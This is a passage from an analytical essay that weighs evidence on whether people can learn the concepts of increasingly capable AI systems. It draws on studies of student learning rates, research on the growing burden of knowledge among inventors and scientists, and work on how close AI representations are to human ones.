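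A more technical problem is that the statistical model fits a straight line to each student's progress. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and closely reproduced the original figures. They then fitted the same model to only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible for 20 of the datasets. The estimated spread in initial knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent. One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and more slowly later, so a line through the early attempts is steeper than a line through all of them. Students who practise for different lengths of time can therefore seem more alike, or less alike, than they are. This makes the claim that everyone learns at nearly the same speed uncertain.

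For the prerequisite depth argument, the number of attempts students need matters more than the differences between students. In most of the original data sets, which run up to university level, the typical student needed between 5 and 15 attempts per component. Even university students, with many years of practice at learning, needed several attempts at each new skill. This supports premise 3, although the figures come from introductory material and from what Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner* calls "the right conditions".

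These components are much smaller than the 20-hour concepts in the earlier calculations. If an attempt takes two minutes, which is only a guess, seven attempts take 14 minutes. A 20-hour concept would then correspond to about 85 components, or fewer if instruction time is included.

Eighty per cent accuracy is also a weak basis for learning concepts that depend on many earlier ones. If a task uses ten earlier skills and a student gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the student will get all ten right only about 11 per cent of the time. With 95 per cent accuracy on each skill, this rises to 60 per cent. At the typical rate of improvement that Koedinger and colleagues estimate, going from 80 to 95 per cent would take about 17 more attempts on top of the first seven. Students get some of this practice when they use the skill in later work, but seven attempts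 is probably too few for a concept that many others depend on.

The amount of practice a step takes also varies considerably between skills. In the reanalysis by Lee and colleagues, as in the original, learning rates differed far more between skills than between students. The mathematical level of the material does not seem to be the cause, at least in chemistry. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges, found nearly the same learning rate for topics with more and less mathematics, and for students with stronger and weaker mathematical preparation. The students with weaker preparation started further behind, so they needed more practice, but each attempt helped them about as much.

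Some steps may require a new system of concepts that the learner could not express in terms of the old one. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children sometimes acquire such systems, through a process that *Precis of the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2011) calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Counting is her best-known example. Children first learn to recite the number words as a largely meaningless list. They slowly learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and only then realise that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before it. Learning to count this way usually takes a year or more, compared with minutes for a typical component in the software data. If machine concepts require many steps like this, an average drawn from school exercises will badly underestimate how long they take to learn.

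### Whether knowledge speeds up learning

Premise 3 would be doubtful if each new concept made the next one faster to learn, without limit. People often assume something like this when they say that knowledge builds on knowledge. *Domain-Specific Prior Knowledge and Learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption by combining 8,776 results on how people's knowledge of a subject before a period of learning relates to what they know afterwards or how much they gain.

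Prior knowledge predicted final knowledge well, with a correlation of 0.53, but it hardly predicted how much people learned, with an average correlation within 0.06 of zero. The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement, so a student who goes from 0 to 50 per cent on a test and one who goes from 80 to 90 per cent have both gained half of what they could. The second student still finishes ahead, which is how prior knowledge can predict final scores without predicting learning.

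The second finding is compatible with premise 1, even though the premise suggests that people who have more of the prerequisites should learn more. Suppose every student in a calculus class already knows algebra. Other differences in what they know might have little effect on their progress. A student who knew no algebra would learn almost nothing, but would seldom be in the class. A correlation across the students in the class therefore cannot show what happens to someone who lacks an essential concept. Simonsmeier and colleagues call for experiments on whether a learner's knowledge becomes useful only above some threshold.

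Prior knowledge can also get in the way. Children who know whole numbers well may expect fractions to behave like them, and must learn that there is always another fraction between any two. Such cases help explain why the results vary so much. Simonsmeier and colleagues estimate that the correlation between prior knowledge and learning in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.69 to 0.62. Brod (2021), in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, suggests that the effect depends on whether learners bring their knowledge to mind, whether it is relevant, and whether it fits the new material. A machine concept that cuts across familiar categories might not fit what experts already know, and they could then find it harder to learn than its place in the prerequisite graph suggests.

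The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about whether people need prerequisites, but it gives premise 3 some support. On average, people who knew more did not learn much faster, so there is no general reason to expect the steps to get easier along the path. The support is limited because most of these comparisons are between different learners and do not follow one person through hundreds of connected concepts.

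### Limits on human information

Another way to estimate how much a person can learn in a lifetime is to count information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used the rates at which people gain and lose long-term memories to estimate that an adult remembers roughly a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people process about 10 bits a second in their behaviour. For example, a fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly easy to predict.

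At 10 bits a second, a working life of 80,000 hours comes to about 2.9 billion bits, the same order of magnitude as Landauer's figure. But converting either figure into a number of concepts requires knowing how many bits a concept takes. A billion bits would be enough for a million concepts at 1,000 bits each, or 10,000 concepts at 100,000 bits each. The number of bits a concept takes also depends on what the learner already knows, as the rule about even numbers shows.

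People also learn much more slowly than these rates would allow. Picking out the egg rule from the 6,174 formulas with two operations takes about 13 bits, which is little more than a second at Zheng and Meister's rate. Participants spent about ten minutes on the task, and more than 60 per cent of them failed to state the rule even when the examples came in the helpful order. People are likely to run out of time to search for a concept and practise it long before they reach any limit on bits.

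## Has it become more costly to reach the frontier of human knowledge?

The psychological evidence comes from tasks lasting a few minutes and courses lasting a few months. Research careers are a much longer test of whether each generation has more to learn than the last, as Mesoudi's models assume. Over the past century, people have started research careers later and specialised more narrowly. But their training time has grown far less than the amount there is to know, and the economist who has studied this most closely found an exception that poses a problem for the prerequisite depth argument.

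### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) begins by observing that nobody can inherit an engineer's training the way they can inherit a factory. Everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate, however much earlier generations discovered. Jones calls the resulting difficulty the burden of knowledge.

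Newcomers can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a smaller part of the field and relying on other people for the rest. Jones illustrates the second response with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, probably the only person in the world who knew how to do it.

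Jones expresses the choice as an equation:

E = (*b* × D)^ε

E is the cost of a person's education, and D is the amount of foundational knowledge behind an area such as aircraft or drugs. The breadth *b* is the share of that knowledge the person learns, and ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost rises as the person learns more. In a companion paper, Jones uses the simpler E = *b*D, where E is training time.

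Suppose that learning everything behind a field would take 40 years, so that learning a quarter of it takes 10. If the total then doubles to 80 years, a newcomer can spend 20 years learning a quarter, 10 years learning an eighth, or choose something in between. Working out how much there is to learn (*D*) therefore requires knowing both how many years people train (*E*) and what fraction of the total they learn (*b*), since *D* = *E* / *b*.

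Jones calls D the "depth of knowledge", but it is closer to the total effort of learning everything in a field's missing set, and has little to do with the length of a chain of prerequisites.

### Evidence from patents

To test the idea, Jones used records of 2.1 million patents the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The records include the inventors' names and the earlier patents each patent cites, but not the inventors' ages, so Jones looked up names and postal codes on a website of birth dates. He found a unique match for 56,281 inventors.

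He treats a person's first patent as a rough sign that their training has ended. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. This average rose in 29 of 36 technical categories.

Teams also grew, from an average of 1.73 inventors per patent in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, an increase of 35 per cent. The trend was upward in all 36 categories. Jones measured specialisation by checking whether inventors who worked alone switched technical fields between one patent and the next. He left out teams because a specialist can enter a new field by joining people who already know it. The probability that a lone inventor would switch fields fell by about 6 per cent per decade.

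These trends are more informative together than alone. People trained for longer but became narrower, which is what one would expect if D had grown. If the amount of knowledge in a field had stayed the same, longer training should have made them broader.

Jones also compared inventions that had more and less knowledge behind them. A patent cites earlier patents, which in turn cite others. He counted all the patents in this citation tree and used the logarithm of the count as a measure of the knowledge behind the invention. This only loosely resembles counting a missing set, because an inventor may cite a patent without having needed it, and the trees stop at 1975, when the citation records begin.

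Inventions with larger trees had larger teams. Among those with the largest trees, an increase in tree size of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary) was associated with about one extra inventor. Lone inventors were also less likely to change fields if their first patent had a large tree.

However, they were hardly any older at their first patent. A tree one standard deviation larger was associated with a first patent at most 0.1 years, or about five weeks, later. That difference disappeared when Jones controlled for the number of patents each invention cited directly. The average age at first patent was 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and amusement device patents averaged 1.41, but people began patenting in both areas at nearly the same age.

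The method could explain some of this similarity, since averages for people between 25 and 35 cannot differ by much. Jones also found nearly identical ages across fields with other age ranges, so the method probably does not explain all of it.

### Why inventors in different fields start at the same age

Jones explains the similar ages with a model in which people choose both their field and how much to study. If drug research required more study than toy design and paid no better, fewer people would enter it. Those who did would be less likely to duplicate one another's ideas, so each would earn more. Jones assumes that this adjustment continues until expected lifetime incomes are equal in every field.

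In the model, people always spend the same fraction of their lifetime income on education, so people with equal incomes get equal amounts of education, whatever their field. If drug research has twice as much foundational knowledge as toy design, a drug researcher covers half as large a share of their field as a toy designer with the same education. Jones also assumes that a team's members must together cover the whole field. If each person covers a share *b*, the team needs 1 / *b* members, rounded up. It therefore needs three members when each covers 40 per cent of the field and five when each covers 20 per cent.

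In the model, each generation gets more education than the last because incomes rise. People also become more specialized only if knowledge grows faster than the amount their extra education allows them to learn.

The similar ages weaken this history as evidence that chains are lengthening. If the extra knowledge behind drugs formed a single chain, a specialist couldn't skip any of it, and drug researchers would have to start later than toy designers. Specialising saves time only when people can leave whole branches to someone else. The comparison therefore suggests that fields with more knowledge mostly have more concepts side by side, rather than longer chains.

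The rise in starting ages over time could also partly reflect longer chains of prerequisites, but the patent records can't be used to distinguish longer chains from a larger number of separate prerequisites. The difference matters for machine concepts because people might be able to divide separate prerequisites among themselves, whereas every specialist who wanted to understand a concept at the end of a long chain would have to learn the whole chain.

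### Later starts among scientists

The rise over time also appears among major discoveries. In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones studied winners of the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, together with 286 inventors listed in two histories of technology. Their average age when they made their great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. After adjusting for changes in the mix of fields and countries, he estimated the increase at about eight years.

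Part of the increase came from ageing populations rather than from changes in learning. As the century went on, there were more older people to make discoveries. Jones used United States census data to estimate how productive the American innovators were at each age, and attributed about three of the eight years to the ageing population. Most of the rest came from later starts. He estimates that these innovators typically became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. They did not make up for the delay by being more productive later in life, and Jones calculates that an innovator's expected lifetime output fell by about 30 per cent.

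By the end of the century, the Nobel winners were also receiving their highest degrees about four years later than at its start. To check whether training has to come first, Jones looked at those who were between their first and final degrees when a world war broke out. They finished their doctorates about two years later than expected, so they seem to have made up the training they missed. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great achievements two to three years later, but the First World War had little effect on the age of achievement. The delays support the view that scientists need their training, although they don't show which concepts in the training scientists need.

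Physics is an exception to the upward trend. The ages at which physicists earned doctorates and made great discoveries fell in the early twentieth century until the late 1920s, just as quantum mechanics became established, and then rose again. Jones suggests that the failure of the older theory left young physicists with less to learn before they could do important work. If so, a revolution can reduce how much people must learn to reach the frontier, as Deutsch argues, but this one did so only for a time. Jones sees no similar fall in the other fields he studied.

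Mathematics is a useful comparison because mathematicians need little equipment and can often work alone. In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. The average age at first publication in one of these journals rose, as did the number of co-authors per article and the number of references in single-author articles. In *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, Schweitzer and Brendel (2021) also found that first publications came later in economics over 45 years. But a first article in a top journal is a less direct sign of completed training than a doctorate. If more people compete for the same pages, mathematicians may publish later even if they don't have more to learn.

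The collapse of the Soviet Union provided something closer to an experiment. Soviet mathematicians had worked in partial isolation from the West and were especially strong in certain subfields. When their work became widely available around 1990, the frontier in those subfields suddenly moved outward for mathematicians elsewhere. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, compared these subfields with others where Soviet work had been weaker. Teams grew more in the subfields with a strong Soviet tradition, and researchers there became more specialised. General changes in universities or funding are a poor explanation for this difference, because they would have affected both groups of subfields. But the comparison doesn't estimate how many extra years of study the Soviet results required.

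### The cost of changing fields

If researchers respond to the burden of knowledge by specialising, they should find it increasingly hard to work outside their specialities. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature*, by measuring how far each new piece of work departed from the researchers' earlier work. A score near zero means that the new work draws on much the same material as before, and a score of one means that the material is entirely new to the researchers, though not necessarily to science.

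The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work tended to have. Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty, and found it across fields and career stages. Jones, one of the researchers, presented the results in an April 2026 talk that the San Francisco Fed published as *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026). He showed that the penalty was larger for papers from the 1990s than for those from the 1970s, and larger still for those from the 2010s. Patents followed the same pattern.

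A growing burden of knowledge would explain this, because someone entering a new field now has more to learn than a similar newcomer did fifty years ago. But an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might also account for some of the result. Newcomers may also have fewer colleagues who know their work and will cite it. The penalty is therefore good evidence that moving between fields has become harder, but weaker evidence that the amount to learn is the reason.

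### Other reasons for later starts

A lack of funding can delay a scientist's career even when the scientist is ready to work. Biomedical scientists in the United States often begin to lead independent research when they receive their first R01 grant from the National Institutes of Health. According to the blog Nintil, the average age at a first R01 rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 43 in 2016. This increase of about two years per decade is three times the rate that Jones found for the age at first patent. Biology is unlikely to have become harder to learn that quickly, so competition for grants probably explains a good part of the delay.

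Scientists may also train for longer to build the reputation they need to win funding. Jones accepts that this could contribute, but points out that prizewinning economists, who have had little need for large grants, also made their great discoveries later in life.

Training could also have grown longer because employers demand more credentials. When many people with doctorates apply for a few university posts, an extra research position helps a candidate stand out even if it teaches them little they need. Jones's main reply to such explanations is that researchers have become more specialised as well as older. Longer training meant only to impress employers wouldn't make people specialise.

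This reply is strong against credentials as the only cause but weaker against a combination of causes. Credentials could have lengthened training while the growth of the research community encouraged specialisation. A large city can support heart surgeons and dermatologists where a small town supports one general doctor, even if both have access to the same medical knowledge. Similarly, a field with 10,000 researchers can support narrower specialities than one with 100. The Soviet case helps answer this combined explanation, because the amount of available knowledge changed abruptly in some subfields and specialisation followed.

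Longer lives are a less convincing explanation. Someone who expects a longer career has more time to benefit from extra study, but a ten-year-old in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few great achievements come after that age.

The patent data are also limited because Jones had ages for only 7.5 per cent of American inventors. He needed postal codes to find ages, and the records gave them only for inventors who had not yet assigned the patent rights to a company or another organisation. The sample therefore favours people who had at some point worked independently. Jones compared these inventors with the rest and found mostly small differences once he allowed for patent ownership and team size. This makes serious bias less likely, though it can't rule out differences in training that the records do not cover.

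Economists also use the burden of knowledge to explain why research now seems to produce less per person employed in it. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that scientific institutions may waste resources, or that good ideas may face more obstacles on the way to becoming products. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ando and colleagues that research in American manufacturing has become better at producing useful ideas. Both sources could be right even if newcomers have more to learn than they used to.

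### How much the cost has risen

The amount of recorded knowledge has grown much faster than the time people spend learning it. The United States numbers its patents in order, and the first patent of 1900 was number 640,167 and the first of 2000 was 6,009,555, so the total grew more than ninefold. Over the same century, the age at which Jones's innovators became active in research rose from about 23 to about 31. If their education began at six, it lengthened from 17 years to 25, an increase of just under 50 per cent.

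The effort of learning probably rose much less than ninefold, because no inventor needs to read every patent. Many patents describe small variations or abandoned ideas. Specialists also skip most of what remains, and can learn some of the rest in compressed form. The increase in training time, by contrast, probably understates how much more there is to know, because it leaves out what people no longer learn now that they specialise.

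The equation D = E / *b* gives a rough estimate that accounts for both responses. If starting ages rose at 0.66 years per decade from 1975 to 1999, training lengthened by about 1.6 years, or 7 per cent of the 23 years between the ages of six and 29. Teams grew by 35 per cent. If this means that each inventor covered a correspondingly smaller share of the field, the amount of knowledge behind an invention rose by about 44 per cent. If breadth is measured by the fall in field switching instead, the increase is about 24 per cent. The number of patents ever granted rose by about 56 per cent over much the same period.

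Neither measure of breadth is good. Inventors can form larger teams to share routine work, for example, and the probability of changing fields may not fall in proportion to how much a person knows. But on these figures, the effort needed to learn everything behind an invention grew by around 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. People can adapt to an increase this slow over generations, but we can infer little from it about how they would cope if AI systems moved the frontier much faster.

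### AI and the burden of knowledge

In his 2026 talk, Jones was fairly optimistic about the effect of AI on this burden. A human researcher can be expert in only a small area, whereas a large language model has learned from text across all areas and can combine ideas that no individual would know. He expects research teams to shrink as AI systems take over some of the work that now requires collaborators.

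Jones doubts that this will transform the pace of research, because most projects need many different kinds of work. Suppose that AI systems did half the tasks in a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed. The project would still take half as long as before, so research would only double in speed. Jones gives laboratory experiments as an example of a slow task. Human learning could be another, wherever somebody has to understand a result before anyone can act on it.

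Jones also warns that language models make mistakes, which are especially hard to notice outside one's own field. This limits how much learning a researcher can safely skip. A biologist who has an AI system do the statistics saves the time needed to learn statistics, but can't easily tell whether the analysis is wrong.

Mi and colleagues give a more mixed answer in a mathematical model. They assume that AI systems condense existing knowledge and that human researchers use the condensed version to produce new ideas. The amount that reaches a researcher is the total stock of knowledge divided by the power of the AI technology. If both double, the researcher has no more to absorb than before.

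In Mi and colleagues' model, researchers are most productive with an intermediate amount of information, because with too little they lack material for new ideas and with too much they cannot process it. More powerful AI can therefore help by removing excess information, or do harm by filtering out something that would later have proved valuable. Faster progress in AI raises researchers' productivity when the condensed knowledge reaching them is either very scarce or very abundant. At intermediate levels it lowers productivity, which Mi and colleagues call an AI trap. They do not use data to estimate which of these situations actual researchers are in.

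Some evidence suggests that AI tools are drawing researchers towards familiar subjects. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study published in January 2026, in which James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues analysed 41 million papers. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, and their careers advanced faster. But the tools favoured established fields over new ideas, so researchers who publish more with AI are not necessarily using it to reach parts of the frontier that previously required too much learning.

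Most of these forecasts concern researchers' productivity, which could rise without improving their understanding if they use an AI system's results as a black box. Mi and colleagues also assume that all new ideas come from people. If AI systems produce new concepts themselves, they can add to what people must learn even while making older material easier to absorb.

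## Do more capable machines form concepts further from ours?

Patents and research careers show how fast human knowledge has grown, but AI systems may form concepts that appear in no patent or journal. Premise 2 is that people must take more and more steps to reach those concepts as the systems become more capable. Researchers have compared the inner workings of many AI systems with one another, and sometimes with human brains and judgements, but the similarity they measure is a poor guide to how much a person would have to learn.

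### Three ways to outperform people

An AI system can outperform people without having any concept that people lack. Chess tablebases, for example, record the best play from every position with seven pieces or fewer. Some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves, and no grandmaster could find them unaided. But a computer builds a tablebase by working backwards from the final positions using only the rules of chess, so its advantage is computation. Someone who asks why a particular move wins may get only a huge list of variations, but they have no new concept to learn.

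A system can also combine familiar concepts in a way nobody has tried. Suppose it finds that a formula involving a patient's age, resting pulse and time of surgery predicts how quickly they recover. A doctor already understands all three quantities, so learning the formula takes only one more step. If the system then uses the formula to make other discoveries, the steps start to accumulate.

Finally, a system can form a concept that has no short description in existing terms, so people have to learn it from examples or through new intermediate ideas. Such a concept may still be close to what they know. Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally, says he has learned more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart by studying image classifiers. The features he learned were useful and apparently new to him, but someone who already knows what dogs look like probably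 needs few other concepts to learn them.

Only new combinations and new concepts lengthen the path. A chess program plays better when it runs on a computer ten times as fast, but it uses the same concepts, so better performance alone is not evidence for premise 2.

### Unfamiliar concepts and deep ones

A machine might sort numbers by whether their digits add up to a multiple of seven, as those of 25 and 59 do. This category is unfamiliar to people, who have no word or use for it. But it has a depth of one for a ten-year-old who can add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers, and the child could learn it in a minute.

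Standard deviation, by contrast, is a measure of spread found in any statistics textbook. To understand it, the child must first learn about averages, negative numbers, deviations from an average, squares, square roots and variance (the average of the squared deviations). Counting standard deviation itself, the missing set has seven members. The longest chain runs from averages through deviations and variance to standard deviation, so the depth is four. The concept is familiar to people in general, but for this child it is much deeper than the strange category of numbers.

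Comparing behaviour would not reveal the difference. Suppose the machine ranks lists of three numbers by standard deviation, while the child ranks them by the gap between the largest and smallest number. For three numbers, the standard deviation is always between 41 and 47 per cent of that gap, so the two rankings can disagree only about lists whose gaps are within about 16 per cent of each other. A researcher who compared the rankings would find the child and the machine very similar, although the child would need seven more concepts to understand the machine's ranking. The researcher would find the machine that adds up digits very different from the child.

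### Olah's curve

The best-known case for growing distance is a curve that Chris Olah used to draw when he led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the curve. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder because, on Olah's theory, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012.

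Olah expected this improvement to continue until the models reached roughly human performance. After that, he thought, their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. In a comment under Hubinger's post, he called the summary "pretty accurate". In a later reply to another reader about AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, he hoped that people could understand its abstractions with effort. He expected that as abstractions became more alien they would "take more and more effort to understand". The prerequisite depth argument reaches a very similar conclusion.

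Olah had some evidence for the rising part of the curve, but the fall beyond human performance was a prediction. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post in the same discussion, doubted even the evidence for the rise. He noted that researchers didn't know how the networks built their apparent concepts, and that the images that most strongly activate a single unit can look bizarre. He added that a concept can be easy to understand and still be hard to find inside a network, just as neuroscientists struggle to find ordinary human concepts in the wiring of a brain. Olah's curve therefore doesn't show whether a model is hard to interpret because its concepts are deep or because our tools are poor.

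A more general argument is that training adjusts a network until it performs its task well, and nothing in that process favours human concepts. Those concepts suit human senses and purposes, and minds that can hold only a few items at once. A system with room for hundreds of items could apply in one step a rule that people would have to break into parts. To learn that rule, people might need to learn intermediate concepts that the system never had.

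This argument makes unfamiliar concepts likely, at least where people's concepts are not the best available. It gives weaker support for growing prerequisite depth, because the most useful concept that people lack could be one step away from the concepts they have. Optimisation also doesn't favour long constructions for their own sake, and machines may need manageable routes to their concepts too.

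### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, expects machines to share most of our concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference at a distance. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but you need only a few numbers, such as the temperature, to calculate its pressure on the container. On this view, such summaries are features of the world, many kinds of learners will arrive at the same ones, and most ordinary human concepts are summaries of this kind.

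The hypothesis is most plausible when learners observe the same world, care about the same large-scale events and cannot track every detail. If a system could track far more detail than people can, it might find many additional summaries useful.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) contrasts his view with Yudkowsky's expectation that AI systems will think in fundamentally alien terms. He writes that if natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts will have a faithful and not extremely long translation into a powerful AI system's terms. He gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent.

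A reply to the post, apparently by Yudkowsky, suggests the disagreement is smaller for some subjects. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. For instance, an AI system might have nothing corresponding to "easy to understand" because it doesn't experience effort as people do.

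Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis concerns translating human concepts into the machine's terms, whereas premise 2 concerns translating the machine's concepts into ours. A physicist has a good equivalent for nearly every concept a child has about falling objects, but the child has no equivalent for most of the physicist's. Similarly, an AI system could share all our concepts and have thousands more built on top of them. The hypothesis and premise 2 could therefore both be true. To refute premise 2, defenders of the hypothesis would also have to show that the supply of useful abstractions runs out, or that the additional ones are always close to those people already have.

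### The platonic representation hypothesis

A related hypothesis has produced far more measurements. A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

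Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures with the closest representations in the vision model, and for its caption they listed the ten closest captions in the language model. If three of the ten pictures had their own captions on the second list, the score was 0.3. Better language models tended to have higher average scores.

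Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since challenged the method in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They show that some measures of similarity rise simply because a network is larger. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that the pictures no longer matched the captions, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. The correction lowered the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly had the same neighbours for each item, but not the same distances between neighbours.

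*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the shared neighbours reflect only broad categories. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two models may both place one car next to another because nothing more similar is available. With millions of pictures, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. In the paper's main comparison, the average score for vision and language fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of items, the score for vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew.

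Koepke and colleagues also used 55 older and newer language models to test whether the upward trend had continued, and found that it had not on tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to vision models less accurately than guessing the newer models' average each time.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend does continue when the captions are good enough. Across 21 language models, the correlation between similarity to a vision model and performance on a broad knowledge test was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. The correlation with a science test was 0.73, but there was no significant correlation with a test of mathematical reasoning. One would most expect long chains of prerequisites in mathematics,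 so the convergence is least evident in one of the subjects that matter most to premise 2.

Models may also share structure beyond which items are close neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, connected all the items in each model into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, then compared which items were directly linked. Corrected for chance, the overlap generally grew with model capacity, but it weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. Outside vision and language, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among systems that learn to predict how an environment changes, although the models' design limits it.

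Researchers disagree about how much this proves. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", while *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that part of it may come from spurious correlations. The shuffling test is fairly good evidence that the similarity is not pure chance. The case seems strong for shared broad categories but weak for a single shared model of reality.

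A more basic difficulty for premise 2 is that these studies compare machines with other machines, which could become more alike while moving away from people together. Most of the models also learned from pictures people took and text people wrote, so some of their agreement may come from human habits of description. A system that learns mainly from its own experiments would be less likely to share those habits.

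### Comparisons with human perception

Vision research offers more direct comparisons with humans and other primates. For some years after 2012, networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to respond to images more like neurons in the monkey visual cortex. This supported the idea that a good way of recognising objects would resemble the brain's.

The trend has since reversed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that on three datasets of neural activity and behaviour, the best networks, which now recognise objects about as accurately as people, are becoming worse models of primate vision. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites similar evidence from earlier work. A 2022 study by Kumar and colleagues found that higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, doesn't necessarily bring a network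 closer to people's judgements of which images look alike. Other experiments used images designed to make different networks disagree, and found systematic differences between the networks' predictions and human perception.

This is the best evidence here that capability can increase the distance between machines and people, and the rise and fall resemble Olah's curve. But it comes from one kind of task, and a network can become less like human vision without forming any deep concepts, for example by relying on fine textures that people ignore. A person could perhaps learn to notice some of these textures from a few examples and might never be able to see others, but long study wouldn't be the obstacle in either case.

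The findings also don't contradict the convergence between vision and language models. Two networks can both group dogs with dogs and cars with cars but arrange the pictures within each group differently from people and from each other.

### Different directions of progress

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single scale of capability that Premise 2 seems to assume. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that combining all these abilities into one score requires arbitrary choices about how much each counts. They expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside surprising failures, sometimes within the same subject.

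If they are right, an AI system's unfamiliar concepts may mean that it has developed in a different direction from people, rather than further in the same direction. The objection does not defeat premise 2, though, because the premise can apply to one subject at a time. Successive systems for designing proteins might use deeper and deeper concepts of chemistry even if they were very bad at planning a holiday. But the objection does rule out a single figure for how far "AI" is from human understanding.

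### How depth might grow

No study has measured prerequisite depth. To do that, researchers would have to identify a machine concept, find the shortest sequence of concepts leading to it, check which ones learners could skip, and repeat this for several generations of systems. One study taught AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters, but they already knew an enormous amount about chess, so it cannot show how long the whole sequence is.

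Without such measurements, we can't tell whether depth will stay flat, grow steadily or accelerate as systems improve. The table compares these possibilities using the ladder from the earlier calculations, with two concepts per level and 20 hours to learn each concept. In all three cases, depth starts at ten for the first generation of systems, then either stays there, rises by ten each generation or doubles each generation.

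| Generation | Hours if depth is flat | Hours if depth grows by ten | Hours if depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| 5 | 380 | 1,980 | 6,380 |
| 9 | 380 | 3,580 | 102,380 |

If prerequisite depth doubles with each generation, the ninth generation's concepts take more than a working life of 80,000 hours to learn. If depth instead grows by ten each generation, learning time first exceeds a working life at the 201st generation. If depth stays flat, people must still learn each generation's new concepts, but no concept takes longer to learn than those before it.

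The evidence is compatible with depth staying flat, growing steadily or doubling each generation. Flat depth would fit if useful abstractions are mostly close to ours, and Olah's prediction of increasing effort would fit either kind of growth. Depth could also grow in mathematics while staying flat in image recognition. Early measurements might not distinguish steady growth from doubling, because both give the same depth in the second generation and depths of only 30 and 40, respectively, in the third.

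## How far does compression shorten the path?

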